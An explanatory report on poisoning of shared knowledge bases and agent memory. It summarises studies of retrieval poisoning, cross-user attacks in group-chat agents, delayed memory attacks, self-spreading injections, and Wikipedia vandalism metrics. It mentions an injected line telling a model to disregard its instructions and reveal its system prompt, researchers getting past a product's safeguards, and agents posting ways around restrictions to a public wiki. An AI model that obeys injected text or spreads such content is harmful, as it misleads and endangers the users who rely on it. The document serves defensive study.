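# Protecting shared knowledge bases that many AI agents read from persistent poisoning

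## Shared knowledge bases and how poisoned content reaches agents

A shared knowledge base, such as Wikipedia, is a store of text or facts that many people or programs read and that more than one party can write to. In the past few years, AI agents have begun to read these stores too. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task step by step, calling tools and looking things up. The model's own knowledge ends where its training data ends and includes nothing private, so developers connect agents to outside stores such as encyclopedias, company documents and notes from other agents, and many agents also write to those stores.

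Poisoning means placing false or hostile content in a store so that later readers act on it. The attacker only needs permission to add or change an entry, which everyone has on an open store, and doesn't need access to the model or to anyone's conversation with it. A poisoned entry can mislead every agent that looks it up until someone finds and removes it, whereas a lie in a single chat usually ends with the chat.

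### Four kinds of store

Agents often read copies of public wikis instead of the live sites. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built a test chatbot on a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, which they split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Vandalism and corrections on the live site reach agents that use such a copy only after someone makes a new one.

A company document index does the same job for internal knowledge. *Introducing the Open Knowledge Format* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to work out how a company counts its weekly active users. The answer is scattered across data catalogs, wikis, shared drives and code comments. An index, such as Google Cloud's Knowledge Catalog, gathers this information into one searchable place. Anyone who can edit a document that feeds the index can therefore change what the agents read, whether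 or not they realize it.

Shared agent memory holds what agents chose to save, such as a user's preferences, a project decision or a method that worked. According to *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, the memory product Mem0 keeps separate layers for the conversation, the session, the user and the organisation, and the organisational layer can supply common context to several agents or teams. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let communities of up to 90 agents build common knowledge bases while working on simulated customer-service tasks. A new agent with access to the resulting knowledge did significantly better on unseen telecom tasks than one without it.

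The newest kind is a wiki that language models write. *LLM Wiki*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in April 2026, describes a pattern with three layers: source documents that the model may read but never change, interlinked pages that the model writes and maintains, and a file of conventions for doing so. The model "ingests" a new source by working its content into the existing pages, and a single source may affect 10 to 15 of them. It also answers questions from the pages and saves good answers as new pages. From time to time it "lints" the wiki, checking for contradictions and stale claims. Karpathy wrote mainly about personal use but also suggested a team version that draws on chat threads, meeting transcripts and customer calls.

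Two months later, Google turned the pattern into a file format, the Open Knowledge Format. A bundle is a folder of plain text files, one per concept. Each file has a short header of structured fields, of which only the concept's type is required. A second version, 0.2, followed in July. In *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust*, McVeety and Hormati (2026) explain that readers can hold a person accountable for a page that person wrote, but nobody is accountable in that way when an agent generates ten thousand entries overnight and other agents consume them. Version 0.2 therefore added optional fields for an entry's sources, who or what produced it, and who confirmed it.

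These fields are advisory and do not control access. Jiang and colleagues observe that the format specifies how agents exchange knowledge but does not address attacks on memory. The optional labels offer little protection, since an attacker can fill them in too. The format is also new. According to *Open Knowledge Format (OKF)* (2026), a review on a personal blog, at launch Google had built every tool that wrote or read it. Outside developers had released several more by October, but the documentation for Google's catalog connector still described the connector as untested at any scale beyond a 14-file demonstration.

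### The path of one entry

In a hypothetical case, the return period listed on a shop's internal wiki is 30 days, and somebody changes it to 90.

The first step is writing an entry to the knowledge base. On a wiki, a person presses "save", but an agent can read a web page and store a summary of it without anyone deciding to publish anything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that coded 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes a full life cycle in which a system writes, validates, organises, retrieves, acts on, updates, forgets, audits and sometimes rolls back an entry. It calls validation "the missing gate" and rollback the rarest capability.

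Software then indexes the page. It cuts the text into passages, and an encoder model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Agents that search this index can't read a saved entry until it has been indexed. The delay between saving and indexing varies widely. One reader who commented under Karpathy's text runs a store of about 7,500 notes and refreshes the index every ten minutes, while the Wikipedia chatbot above had an index frozen in 2018.

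Then a customer's agent asks how long it has to return a kettle. Retrieval means selecting the stored entries most similar to a query and placing them in the model's context, the text that the model receives before it answers. Zou and colleagues write the similarity score as

$$S(Q,T)=\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T))$$

where $Q$ is the question, $T$ a stored text, $f_Q$ and $f_T$ the encoders, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ a measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree. The system computes the score for the texts in the store and keeps the $k$ highest, five in their experiments. Author, age and the number of people who have checked the text appear nowhere in the formula. Small stores can do without it: in Karpathy's design the model reads a catalogue of one-line summaries and opens the pages that look relevant, which he says works well up to about 100 sources. That catalogue carries no verdict on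 truth either.

The model writes its answer from the question and the retrieved passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). After telling the customer "90 days", as a chatbot would, an agent with the right tools may also issue the refund.

Ordinary descriptions of RAG leave out that an agent may store what it retrieves somewhere else. It may save "returns: 90 days" to its memory, file the answer as a new page, or put it in a summary that a colleague's agent reads next week. AAIF warns that deleting an original can leave its content behind in profiles, summaries, relationship graphs, caches and other downstream memories. By the time someone changes the original back to 30 days, the 90-day figure may be in several places under other authors' names. Another commenter on Karpathy's text worried that the same loop could happen without an attacker, with a model's invention becoming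 accepted as fact over repeated rewrites.

Defenders distinguish between the write path, the steps by which content enters the knowledge base, and the read path, the steps by which it reaches an agent. A defence can act on either path. Agent systems complicate this because content that reaches an agent often then enters another write path.

### Instructions and plain falsehoods

Poisoned content takes two forms that call for different defences. Prompt injection is text in retrieved content that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives a typical example, a line that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and print the opening of its system prompt, which holds the developer's standing directions. False-fact poisoning uses untrue statements that contain no instructions. In the paper's example, a user has 20 Spotify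 playlists, and the attacker plants a memory in which the assistant says there are 15.

An injected instruction is recognisable because it addresses a command to the model where one expects information, so programmers can write rules or train a classifier to spot it. The playlist memory matches a true memory in grammar, tone and length. Its only flaw is that it gives the wrong number for the user's account, which cannot be detected from the text alone. A filter would need the correct number to catch the error, and a system that already had that number would not need the memory. Karunanidhi tested a four-stage filter on 360 such memories, and it rejected none. Defences that stop a model from following instructions in retrieved text do not help much either, because the memory contains no instructions and developers connected the model to the store so that it would use the contents as facts.

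This limit applies to judging a sentence by itself. There may still be evidence outside the sentence, such as other entries that contradict it, its source, its author's record, and what later editors did with it. Wikis have collected such evidence for two decades.

### How few entries decide an answer

*PoisonedRAG* was the first systematic test of how much false text an attacker needs. Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions from each of three public question sets, each with its own store of texts. For each question, they had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer, then added five texts supporting it to a store of millions of texts. The system retrieved five texts per question. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, here the chosen wrong answer.

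The result is for texts they had optimised in two ways. A language model drafted each text, redrafting if necessary until the text alone was enough to produce the wrong answer, and a second component made the text rank highly in the retriever's results for the question. For comparison, they also tested injected instructions and texts optimised only to produce the wrong answer. The figures below are for attacks on PaLM 2, their default model, made without access to the retriever.

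| Question set | Texts in the store | Tuned to persuade and to be found | Tuned to persuade only | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 69% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 57% | 71% |

The attack's success rate stayed around 90% or higher across eight models. The size of the store gave no protection, because the system retrieved only five of its millions of texts, and an attacker with five good texts could fill all five places. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. When the system retrieved more than five passages, some were clean and the success rate fell. An agent that searched in several steps resisted better, though the attack still succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three datasets.

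The models in that experiment date from 2023, and later measurements are lower. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured a 62% success rate for the same method on Natural Questions. The rate dropped to 11% when they expanded the store with more passages containing the correct answer, although another published attack still reached 50%. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, limited the attacker to one text of at most 100 words and tried five attacks on eight models from four vendors. Success depended heavily on the model, and no attack was the strongest on all of them. They suggest that a text that only states a wrong answer, as PoisonedRAG's texts do, may work less well on frontier models because these more readily check retrieved claims against what they learned in training.

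So richer stores help and newer models may help too, but these tests use public trivia. A strong model may already have learned the answer in training, and a large public store can hold many passages that repeat it. Neither advantage applies to the shop's return period, which no model learned in training and which may appear on only one page in the company. Private stores would probably do worse than the recent figures suggest, though this is an inference from how the tests work, not a measurement.

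### How a wiki lives with bad edits

Wikipedia has been open to public editing since 2001. Anyone can change most pages, and on most of those the change goes live immediately. Fairly simple tools for noticing and undoing bad edits keep this workable.

Defenses against vandalism depend on the revision history, which records every version of a page with its author and time. Any reader can compare two versions line by line. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version, and it takes a few seconds, often less time than the vandal spent. Registered editors keep watchlists, which are lists of pages they want to monitor for changes. Volunteers called patrollers read new edits across the whole site, mostly on subjects they know little about. Bots, or automated editing programs, score incoming edits and revert the most blatant vandalism within seconds or minutes. Administrators can lock a page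 or block an account when reverting is not enough.

These groups catch different things. A bot or a hurried patroller will spot obscenities and blanked pages. A plausible wrong date, the wiki equivalent of false-fact poisoning, is more likely to remain until a watcher or passing reader who knows the subject corrects it.

Bad content does appear on such a site, and the defence is to remove it quickly. Two measures show how well this works. Detection latency is the time from when a bad entry becomes readable to when a person or system identifies it. Exposure is counted in poisoned reads, where one poisoned read is one agent retrieving a bad entry once.

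The analogy to test is that a store agents read is a kind of wiki, so the wiki's methods (keep every version, learn from edit histories and authors' records, check risky changes first, undo quickly) should keep it useful even though some of its writers are careless or hostile. The analogy partly holds for Karpathy's wiki, which is stored in git, the version-control system that programmers use, and so automatically has a revision history, but an entry in an agent's memory looks less like a wiki page.

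| | Wiki page | Typical agent memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One page per subject, one current version | Many short entries; old and new ones can match the same query |
| Author | An account or address with a public record | A user, an agent, a tool or an import job |
| Who sees a change | Watchers, patrollers, any reader | Often nobody, until an agent retrieves it |
| What the reader gets | The whole page, with its history a click away | A passage, often without author or date |
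| Effect of removal | Later visitors to the page see the restored text | Summaries, profiles and caches may keep the old text |

The difference in the first row affects corrections. A correction on a wiki replaces the error, but in a memory store it may only be added as another entry, and the error can outrank it if the error's wording fits the question better. The store may even reject the correction. AAIF report that the developers of MemClaw, a shared memory service, found such a flaw in their own live system. Its duplicate check could reject a contradicting entry before the step that would have let it replace the old one.

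Agents are also less likely than human readers to catch an error. A resident who sees the wrong population for her town on a wiki can notice and correct it. An agent usually queries the store because it lacks the fact, so it has little basis for spotting a mistake and may act on the answer immediately. Stored state can also carry authority over an agent that a wiki page does not have over its reader. Ding and colleagues stress this authority, noting that a remembered preference can silently determine the settings of a tool call and a saved credential can open an account long after its owner meant it to lapse.

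Wikis that language models write fall between the two columns. They have pages, links and a full history, but a model may rewrite 15 pages in one pass. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and check the updates himself. He also mentions adding many at once with less supervision, in which case perhaps nobody reads the history.

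## How one poisoned entry affects many users over time

Karunanidhi points out that once an agent with a memory accepts a false statement, the statement comes back in every later session that matches it. If several people share the memory, some of those sessions belong to other people.

When a knowledge base keeps entries across sessions and shares them between users, an attacker needs to poison an entry only once, however many agents later read it. The entry can harm people who never dealt with the attacker, and the harm can come long after it was written. Agents may also copy the error into new entries, which can remain after the original is removed. A knowledge base can have any one of these problems without the rest, and a defence against one may not address the others.

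### One write, many reads

If 20 agents a day look up the shop's return period and the false 90-day figure stays up for five days, one edit causes 100 poisoned reads, and the attacker does nothing after the first minute. A limit on requests per user, which would slow an attacker who had to succeed 100 times, hardly affects one who has to succeed only once. The defender's work grows with every read, because somebody may have to check what the agent told its customer.

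Preparing an attack can be cheap too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that spread through shared files, used an automated search to find wording that worked on a given model, then reused that wording on documents and goals not used in the search. For the four models on which the search succeeded, calls to the target model cost between $1.71 and $198.58. The researchers gave up on a fifth, Grok 4.6, after spending $58.97. Stronger models therefore seem to cost more to attack, but the attacker pays for the search only once.

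### Victims who never meet the attacker

Cross-user poisoning occurs when one user's input to shared state changes what an agent does for other users. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied it in agents that serve a group chat, where the shared state is the chat history that the agent rereads before each reply. In the paper's main example, one member asks the agent to include a certain link in all reminders, as if proposing a helpful policy. Another member later asks for an ordinary reminder and receives the attacker's link with it.

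Defences against prompt injection generally rely on separating the user's instructions, which the model should follow, from retrieved data, which it should only read. That separation doesn't help here, because the attacker is a user and a group agent is supposed to take requests from several users. Patlan and colleagues attribute the failure to training, which teaches models to distinguish a user's text from a developer's but not one user's text from another's.

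The researchers first tried the attack on two existing products, Continua and ElizaOS, on their own Discord server, using their own accounts for every role. They got past Continua's safeguards against this kind of carry-over, and the agent put the attacker's link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS sent cryptocurrency to another user's account. These two cases show that the attack can work on real products, but not how often it would succeed.

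To measure how often attacks succeed, the team rewrote 111 single-user tasks from existing benchmarks, covering airline bookings, office work and Slack channels, so that several people had to contribute. A language model played those people. Each simulated person saw only their own group's messages, while the agent saw everything. With one attack and one legitimate task per session, the attack succeeded in 84.9% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, 69.4% on GPT-4.1, 51.0% on GPT-4.1-mini and 18.8% on GPT-4.1-nano. Filtering incoming messages lowered those rates to 56.3%, 43.3%, 30.7% and 6.8%, respectively.

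Standard prompt injections, hidden in documents and tool results, succeeded less than 4% of the time against the same models on the office and Slack tasks. The models therefore usually ignored commands hidden in this material but still applied one user's command to other users. The smallest model resisted best, perhaps because it was the worst at continuing to follow any standing request. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

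The attacks also continued to work after the attacker stopped sending messages. When five tasks ran at once, the attacks compromised at least one task in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of office sessions. In most of the compromised sessions, they affected at least four of the five tasks.

Patlan and colleagues tested a defence in which a small model sorts users into groups by task and the agent sees only the current group's history. Attack success fell to zero in all three settings. However, the share of legitimate tasks completed on Slack dropped from 81.3% to 66.7%, because sorting mistakes hid messages that the agent needed. Completion fell by less than three points on airline tasks and rose by three on office tasks. The defence does not protect people in the attacker's own group. It is also vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many identities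 to get into many groups.

### Contamination without an attacker

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the problem remains even without an attacker. A user tells the agent something sensible for one task, and the agent stores it and later applies it to another user's task, where it is wrong. The paper distinguishes three types of contamination by what carries over. Semantic contamination changes what a word means. For example, one user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent uses that meaning for a colleague who wants the calendar year. Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes data, for example by rounding costs to whole numbers. Procedural contamination changes the method, such as counting each patient once when the next user wants every occurrence.

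The researchers tested two kinds of shared state, using GPT-4o as the model for both. The first was the shared memory of EHRAgent, an agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It stores solved questions with their code and reuses similar ones as examples. The hospital data came from two public collections, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second was the shared conversation in MURMUR's Slack setting. The team wrote 34 harmless conventions and paired each with up to three related tasks, all of which the agent completed correctly without the convention. The table gives the share of runs in which the convention changed the outcome.

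| | Hospital memory (MIMIC-III) | Hospital memory (eICU) | Slack conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All types | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |
| All types, with sanitisation | 41% | 33% | 6% |

The researchers chose tasks that each convention could plausibly affect, so these rates apply to related questions and don't measure the share of an office's everyday questions that would go wrong.

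The last row shows the effect of a write-time sanitiser. Before the system stores an interaction, a language model rewrites it to keep the reusable content and drop one user's preferences, or stores nothing if it can't separate the two. This nearly solved the problem for conversation. It did much less for the hospital memory, because the rewriter cleaned the text of each record but left the code alone. It would remove an explanation about rounding but leave the rounding function in the program, and the agent would copy that function for the next user. Procedural conventions were the hardest to remove (44% to 41% on MIMIC-III, 64% to 50% on eICU), since they shape a whole program instead of one line.

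Most of these errors would be hard for a user to notice. On eICU without the sanitiser, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, 41% of failures produced no answer, which at least alerts the user.

Defences that look for malice have little to detect here, because the entry has no hostile author or suspicious instruction, and the stored statement was correct for the person who made it. Attackers can exploit the same gap, as with the planted playlist count. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection also failed on poison phrased as a plausible policy.

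It would be better to check whether an entry applies to the current user, task and date. Yang and colleagues suggest recording who an entry came from and which task it belonged to, and having the agent validate it again before using it for someone else, but they did not test this. In simple cases, wiki editors already correct errors without having to establish malice. They can revert an edit to restore the right date, whether the wrong one was a lie or a mistake.

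### Effects that arrive later

A poisoned entry does nothing until somebody asks a question that retrieves it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage of such a delayed attack separately. A hostile document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user, for instance that she prefers a certain brand of drink. The memory then stays unused until a conversation about drinks.

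Researchers tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant, saved false preferences and beliefs in 64% of cases, while GPT-5.5 saved them in 99.8%. Memories meant to trigger an action, such as running a particular program, were harder to plant, with rates from 6.5% on Sonnet to 97% on GPT-5.4.

The later stages, retrieval and use, depended on the subject of the new conversation. When the conversation was related to a false preference, the system retrieved the memory 90–95% of the time, and models given the memory acted on it 42–85% of the time. In unrelated conversations, the rates were 3–8% for retrieval and 0–6% for use. With all stages combined, false preferences changed behaviour in 41–74% of related conversations and at most 1% of unrelated ones. Action memories did so in 3–66% of related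 conversations and at most 5% of unrelated ones.

This pattern makes a poisoned assistant hard to catch by sampling. A tester who asks it ordinary questions will probably see nothing wrong unless one of them matches the planted memory. By the time a matching question comes up, the hostile document is no longer in the conversation, so a user who sees the bad answer has no obvious reason to suspect the document and may blame the model.

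Pulipaka and colleagues also tried warnings in the system prompt. On the model Kimi K2.6, an optimised warning reduced the rate of saved false preferences from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when they tuned the attack against the warning. With the same warning, the rate stayed at or near zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a planted memory remains effective. A simulated email assistant reads one hostile email, which plants an instruction in its memory. It then goes through up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as taxes or health. The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails the user's personal details to the attacker. After 100 sessions, it still succeeded in 80–100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15–85% with GPT-5-mini.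 The success rate varied widely with the order of the sessions but did not steadily decline.

The team compared four defences. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable memory, the type closest to a shared knowledge base. "Average usefulness" is the mean success rate over seven kinds of legitimate task.

| Defence | Attack success | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
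| Store only what the user typed | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing from sessions that read outside content | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each stored entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Label outside content and block sending once it is in use | 0% | 71% |

Both defences that averaged 71% left at least one kind of task impossible, such as reading an email and then replying to it.

These defences would also work less well in a shared store. Storing only what users typed works because Das and colleagues assume that the user is honest, but in MURMUR the attacker is one of the users. Blocking outgoing messages prevents data theft but would not stop an agent from telling a customer that she has 90 days to return a kettle. Both delayed-attack studies used one person's memories. In a shared store, the attack would probably take effect sooner because any user's question could retrieve the entry. The person harmed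 might also not be the one whose agent read the hostile document.

### When an error creates more errors

Write-back happens when an agent saves something it has read as a new entry. If the entry was wrong, the store now has two bad entries, and each can produce more. Epidemiologists describe this kind of growth with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. For a knowledge base, it is the average number of new bad entries that one bad entry creates before someone removes it:

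$$R = n \times T \times w$$

Here $n$ is the number of poisoned reads per day, $T$ is the number of days until removal, and $w$ is the chance that a read leads an agent to write a new bad entry. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents. It multiplies the number of hand-offs during the bad state's lifetime by the chance that the recipient adopts that state.

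In the shop example, agents read the false entry 20 times a day for the five days until it is removed. If one read in 50 ends with an agent saving the 90-day figure somewhere else, then $R = 20 \times 5 \times 0.02 = 2$. If each copy is read as often and lasts as long as the original, the false entry leads to 2 copies, then 4, 8 and 16, for a total of 31 entries after four rounds, including the original. Deleting the original after the first round would not stop the spread. The spread could still die out by chance while there are few copies. If each read independently has the same chance of producing a copy, this happens in about one such outbreak in five.

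Now suppose the shop removes bad entries after one day instead of five. Then $R = 20 \times 1 \times 0.02 = 0.4$, and the expected total, including the original, is $1/(1-0.4)$, or about 1.7 entries. $R$ is the same if removal still takes five days but agents save the figure only once in 250 reads. Either way the error dies out, but it does damage first. In the one-day case, 20 agents read the original before the shop removes it.

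The assumption that every copy is read as widely as the original is a strong one. Copies in the same store match the same questions, so a second copy does not double the number of people who ask about returns. But it can take another of the few places in the retrieved results and push out the correct entry. Copies in other stores can reach new readers, and they may last longer because nobody knows to look for them.

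*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured the reproduction number in simulation. Each assistant had a private memory and no direct contact with the others, but their users exchanged documents. In groups of 30 assistants, each one infected early passed the attack to 1.3–2.1 others on average, depending on the model. These averages are based on only 19 to 30 early infections per model. The number later fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. By the end of the runs, the attack had reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models, and at least 90% of those running the two most susceptible models.

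The attack spread less evenly than the averages suggest. Just over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single document caused 22 of 30 infections, directly or through further copies, and kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Checking the most widely read documents first would therefore be an efficient defense. Resetting an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, because the next infected document it read could infect it again.

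In the main version of that experiment, an outside service run by the attacker restored the attack's wording at every hand-off. Without the service, and on a different model, the attack reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%. When assistants didn't pass the text on intact, they had usually left it out of the next document rather than garbled it.

*AgentWorm* (2026) gives larger numbers, but they come from a mathematical model of an outbreak. It assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and multiplies this by the attack's measured success rate. The result is 2.0 new infections per cycle for the most resistant AI model (5 × 0.40) and 4.2 for the least resistant (5 × 0.84). If operators clean up only 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% of agents end up infected even with the most resistant AI model. If they clean up half, the same equations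 give about 37%, so faster cleanup greatly reduces the modeled outbreak but doesn't end it.

Another approach is to interrupt the loop that Zha and Wang (2026) describe in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, where an agent writes tainted content to a file, later reads the file back into its context, and then takes a consequential action. In closed tests, they observed chains of three agents, including one that crossed between agent frameworks. Their defence allows the write but refuses to load the tainted file while the agent can still take high-risk actions. It blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated on the one framework where they tried it.

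All of these experiments used text designed to spread. A plain falsehood contains no request to copy it and spreads only when agents save it during ordinary work. None of the experiments measured how often agents do this, which is the value of $w$ the shop would need. Wu and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate a cascade and that operators must estimate the reproduction number for each deployment.

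### Separate stores and laboratory conditions

Giving each user a separate memory store limits the harm one user can do to another, but users then lose the benefits of sharing. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies a hospital agent whose doctors and nurses share one memory because one person's past questions help the others. With separate memories, each would start from nothing. Corrections would also stop spreading, so a shop that kept its return policy in a thousand customers' memory stores would have to fix it a thousand times. Separation doesn't give complete protection either, since the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had private memories and were still infected through documents.

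Intermediate arrangements seem more promising, with a common store for facts that everyone needs and narrower stores for preferences and working conventions. MURMUR's task groups were a crude version of this, and the problems they caused on Slack came largely from putting people in the wrong group.

Some laboratory results may also overstate the danger. Sunil and colleagues repeated a known attack that makes the hospital agent confuse one patient with another. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six correct entries, two of them about the patient in question, success fell to 6.67% and 0%. The test covered only one pair of patients and two older models, but the result fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that extra correct passages weaken PoisonedRAG. It doesn't necessarily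 conflict with *Trojan Hippo Bench* either, because the 100 intervening sessions there avoided the sensitive subjects and so probably added little that could compete with the planted memory. Correct material on the same question seems to protect a store, while a large volume of other material may help little.

Other demonstrations depend on unusual systems. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

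### Evidence from real use

Attacks on memory have worked against deployed products. Das and colleagues list demonstrations by security researchers against ChatGPT and Gemini, mostly proofs of concept for flaws that the companies then patched. Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their tests and tried them on the public web versions of three assistants. They planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi.

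Attempts also appear to have occurred outside research. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing injected instructions for AI readers within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. It also cites an OpenAI report that, while the company was training its models against attacks, injections emerged that copy themselves into emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. Neither report includes a count of people harmed.

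The case closest to a shared knowledge base involved no outside attacker. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction, based on the revision history of the public wiki DSEWiki, that found about 18,000 posts by agents describing themselves as OpenAI systems. The posts included answers to tasks and ways around restrictions, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board. Agents were therefore already writing to an open store that other agents read, and some of what they wrote was unsafe to follow. How the agents came to gather there is still unclear. Wu and colleagues consider a hidden channel between them, common task inputs and independent discovery, and conclude that the gathering alone does not show which explanation is correct.

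## How long damage lasts and how many readers it reaches

An error in an entry that agents look up all day does far more harm than the same error in a document that no agent opens, even if both stay up equally long. Defenders can measure how quickly they worked by how long the error stayed up. But if they only have time to check some entries, they need to know how often agents read each one, because that determines how many answers an error there could spoil.

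The harm also depends on who the readers are. Columbia Journalism Review describes a man named Fitzgerald who kept adding an invented quotation to a Wikipedia page. Editors removed his second attempt after six minutes, but the third lasted about 25 hours, and newspapers used the quotation. A view count includes a journalist's visit as just one more view, so it measures harm imperfectly, though better than the number of hours the error stayed up.

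### Damaged views on Wikipedia

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, were the first to measure damage to the site by counting damaged article views. A damaged article view is one viewing of a page while it is damaged. To count these views, they had to work out which versions of each page were damaged and how many people saw each version.

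They relied on Wikipedia's editors to identify damage. Their software looked for reverts that restored a page to exactly the text of an earlier version, then checked the reverting editor's comment. If the comment mentioned vandalism, or showed that an anti-vandalism tool or bot had made the revert, the software marked the versions in between as damaged. To test this rule, three people reviewed 676 versions that editors had later reverted and judged 403 of them to be damaged. Of the versions the rule marked, 77% were damaged (its precision), and it found 62% of the damaged versions (its recall). It missed damage when editors reverted without saying why, and it raised false alarms when editors in an ordinary dispute called each other vandals. A stricter rule, which accepted only comments about vandalism, had 80% precision but only 17% recall.

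The second question was harder because the traffic logs for those years no longer existed. The researchers had a sample of one request in ten from a single month in spring 2007, and they scaled it back in time:

$$r(X,t)=r(X,\text{now})\times\frac{R(t)}{R(\text{now})}\times\frac{Z(\text{now})}{Z(t)}$$

Here $r(X,t)$ is the daily views of article $X$ at time $t$, $R$ is the daily views of the whole site, and $Z$ is the number of articles. A page with 1,000 views a day in April 2007 would have had an estimated 298 a day in June 2004, when the site had about a twentieth of the traffic and a sixth of the articles. The formula assumes that the relative popularity of articles stays roughly the same, which is doubtful for a page about a passing news event.

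Between September 2002 and October 2006, readers viewed Wikipedia articles an estimated 51 billion times, and 188 million of those views, or 0.37%, were of damaged pages. By the last month, the share had risen to 0.67%. Editors repaired 42% of the 2.1 million incidents of damage within one estimated view, so these had almost no effect on readers. But 11% of incidents lasted beyond 100 views, 0.75% beyond 1,000 and 0.06% beyond 10,000.

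These rates are out of date, because vandalism-fighting bots had only just come into wide use, but the uneven spread of damage is still instructive. The average incident caused about 90 damaged views (188 million views divided by 2.1 million incidents), although 42% of incidents caused at most one. Even if all other incidents caused as many damaged views as their ranges allow, the 11% that lasted beyond 100 views caused at least 47% of the total.

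The worst genuine case was the article "Message". Somebody deleted all its text on January 30, 2006, and the page stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. It was the top Google result for the word "message", yet people edited it only about once every 19 days. Priedhorsky and colleagues suggest that the tens of thousands of people who saw the blank page may not have included any Wikipedia editors. Across the site, they found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed a page and how often they edited it.

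Repeated vandalism and incomplete repairs also added to the damage. In October 2006 vandals hit the article "Wiki" so often that over 10% of its 3.1 million views showed a damaged version, although editors repaired most of the edits within minutes or hours. Another vandal replaced the introduction of the actor Daniel Baldwin's page with false text. Someone deleted the false text the next day but did not restore the introduction, which stayed missing for about three months.

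### Errors that nobody reverted

The method detects damage by looking for reverts, so if a wrong date is still on the page, the software treats the page as sound. The recall of 0.62 doesn't cover such cases, because the judges looked only at versions that somebody had later reverted. The errors that are hardest to notice are therefore missing from both the number of damaged views and the repair times.

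Plausible falsehoods were hard to recognise even among the reverted edits. Three judges sorted 308 incidents by type and found misinformation in 20% of them by majority vote. All three saw it in 28 incidents and two saw it in 34, but only one saw it in another 64. The judges were looking for damage and often spent a minute or two on research, which few ordinary readers would do.

The same gap appears in newer work. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has a tool called Automoderator that automatically reverts bad edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?*, a plan for evaluating the tool, gives the goal as reducing readers' exposure to vandalism. But the baseline measure is the median time to revert, and the trial definition of vandalism includes only edits that someone reverts within 12 hours. A false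 statement that lasted 13 hours would therefore be left out, which would make the result look better than if it were counted.

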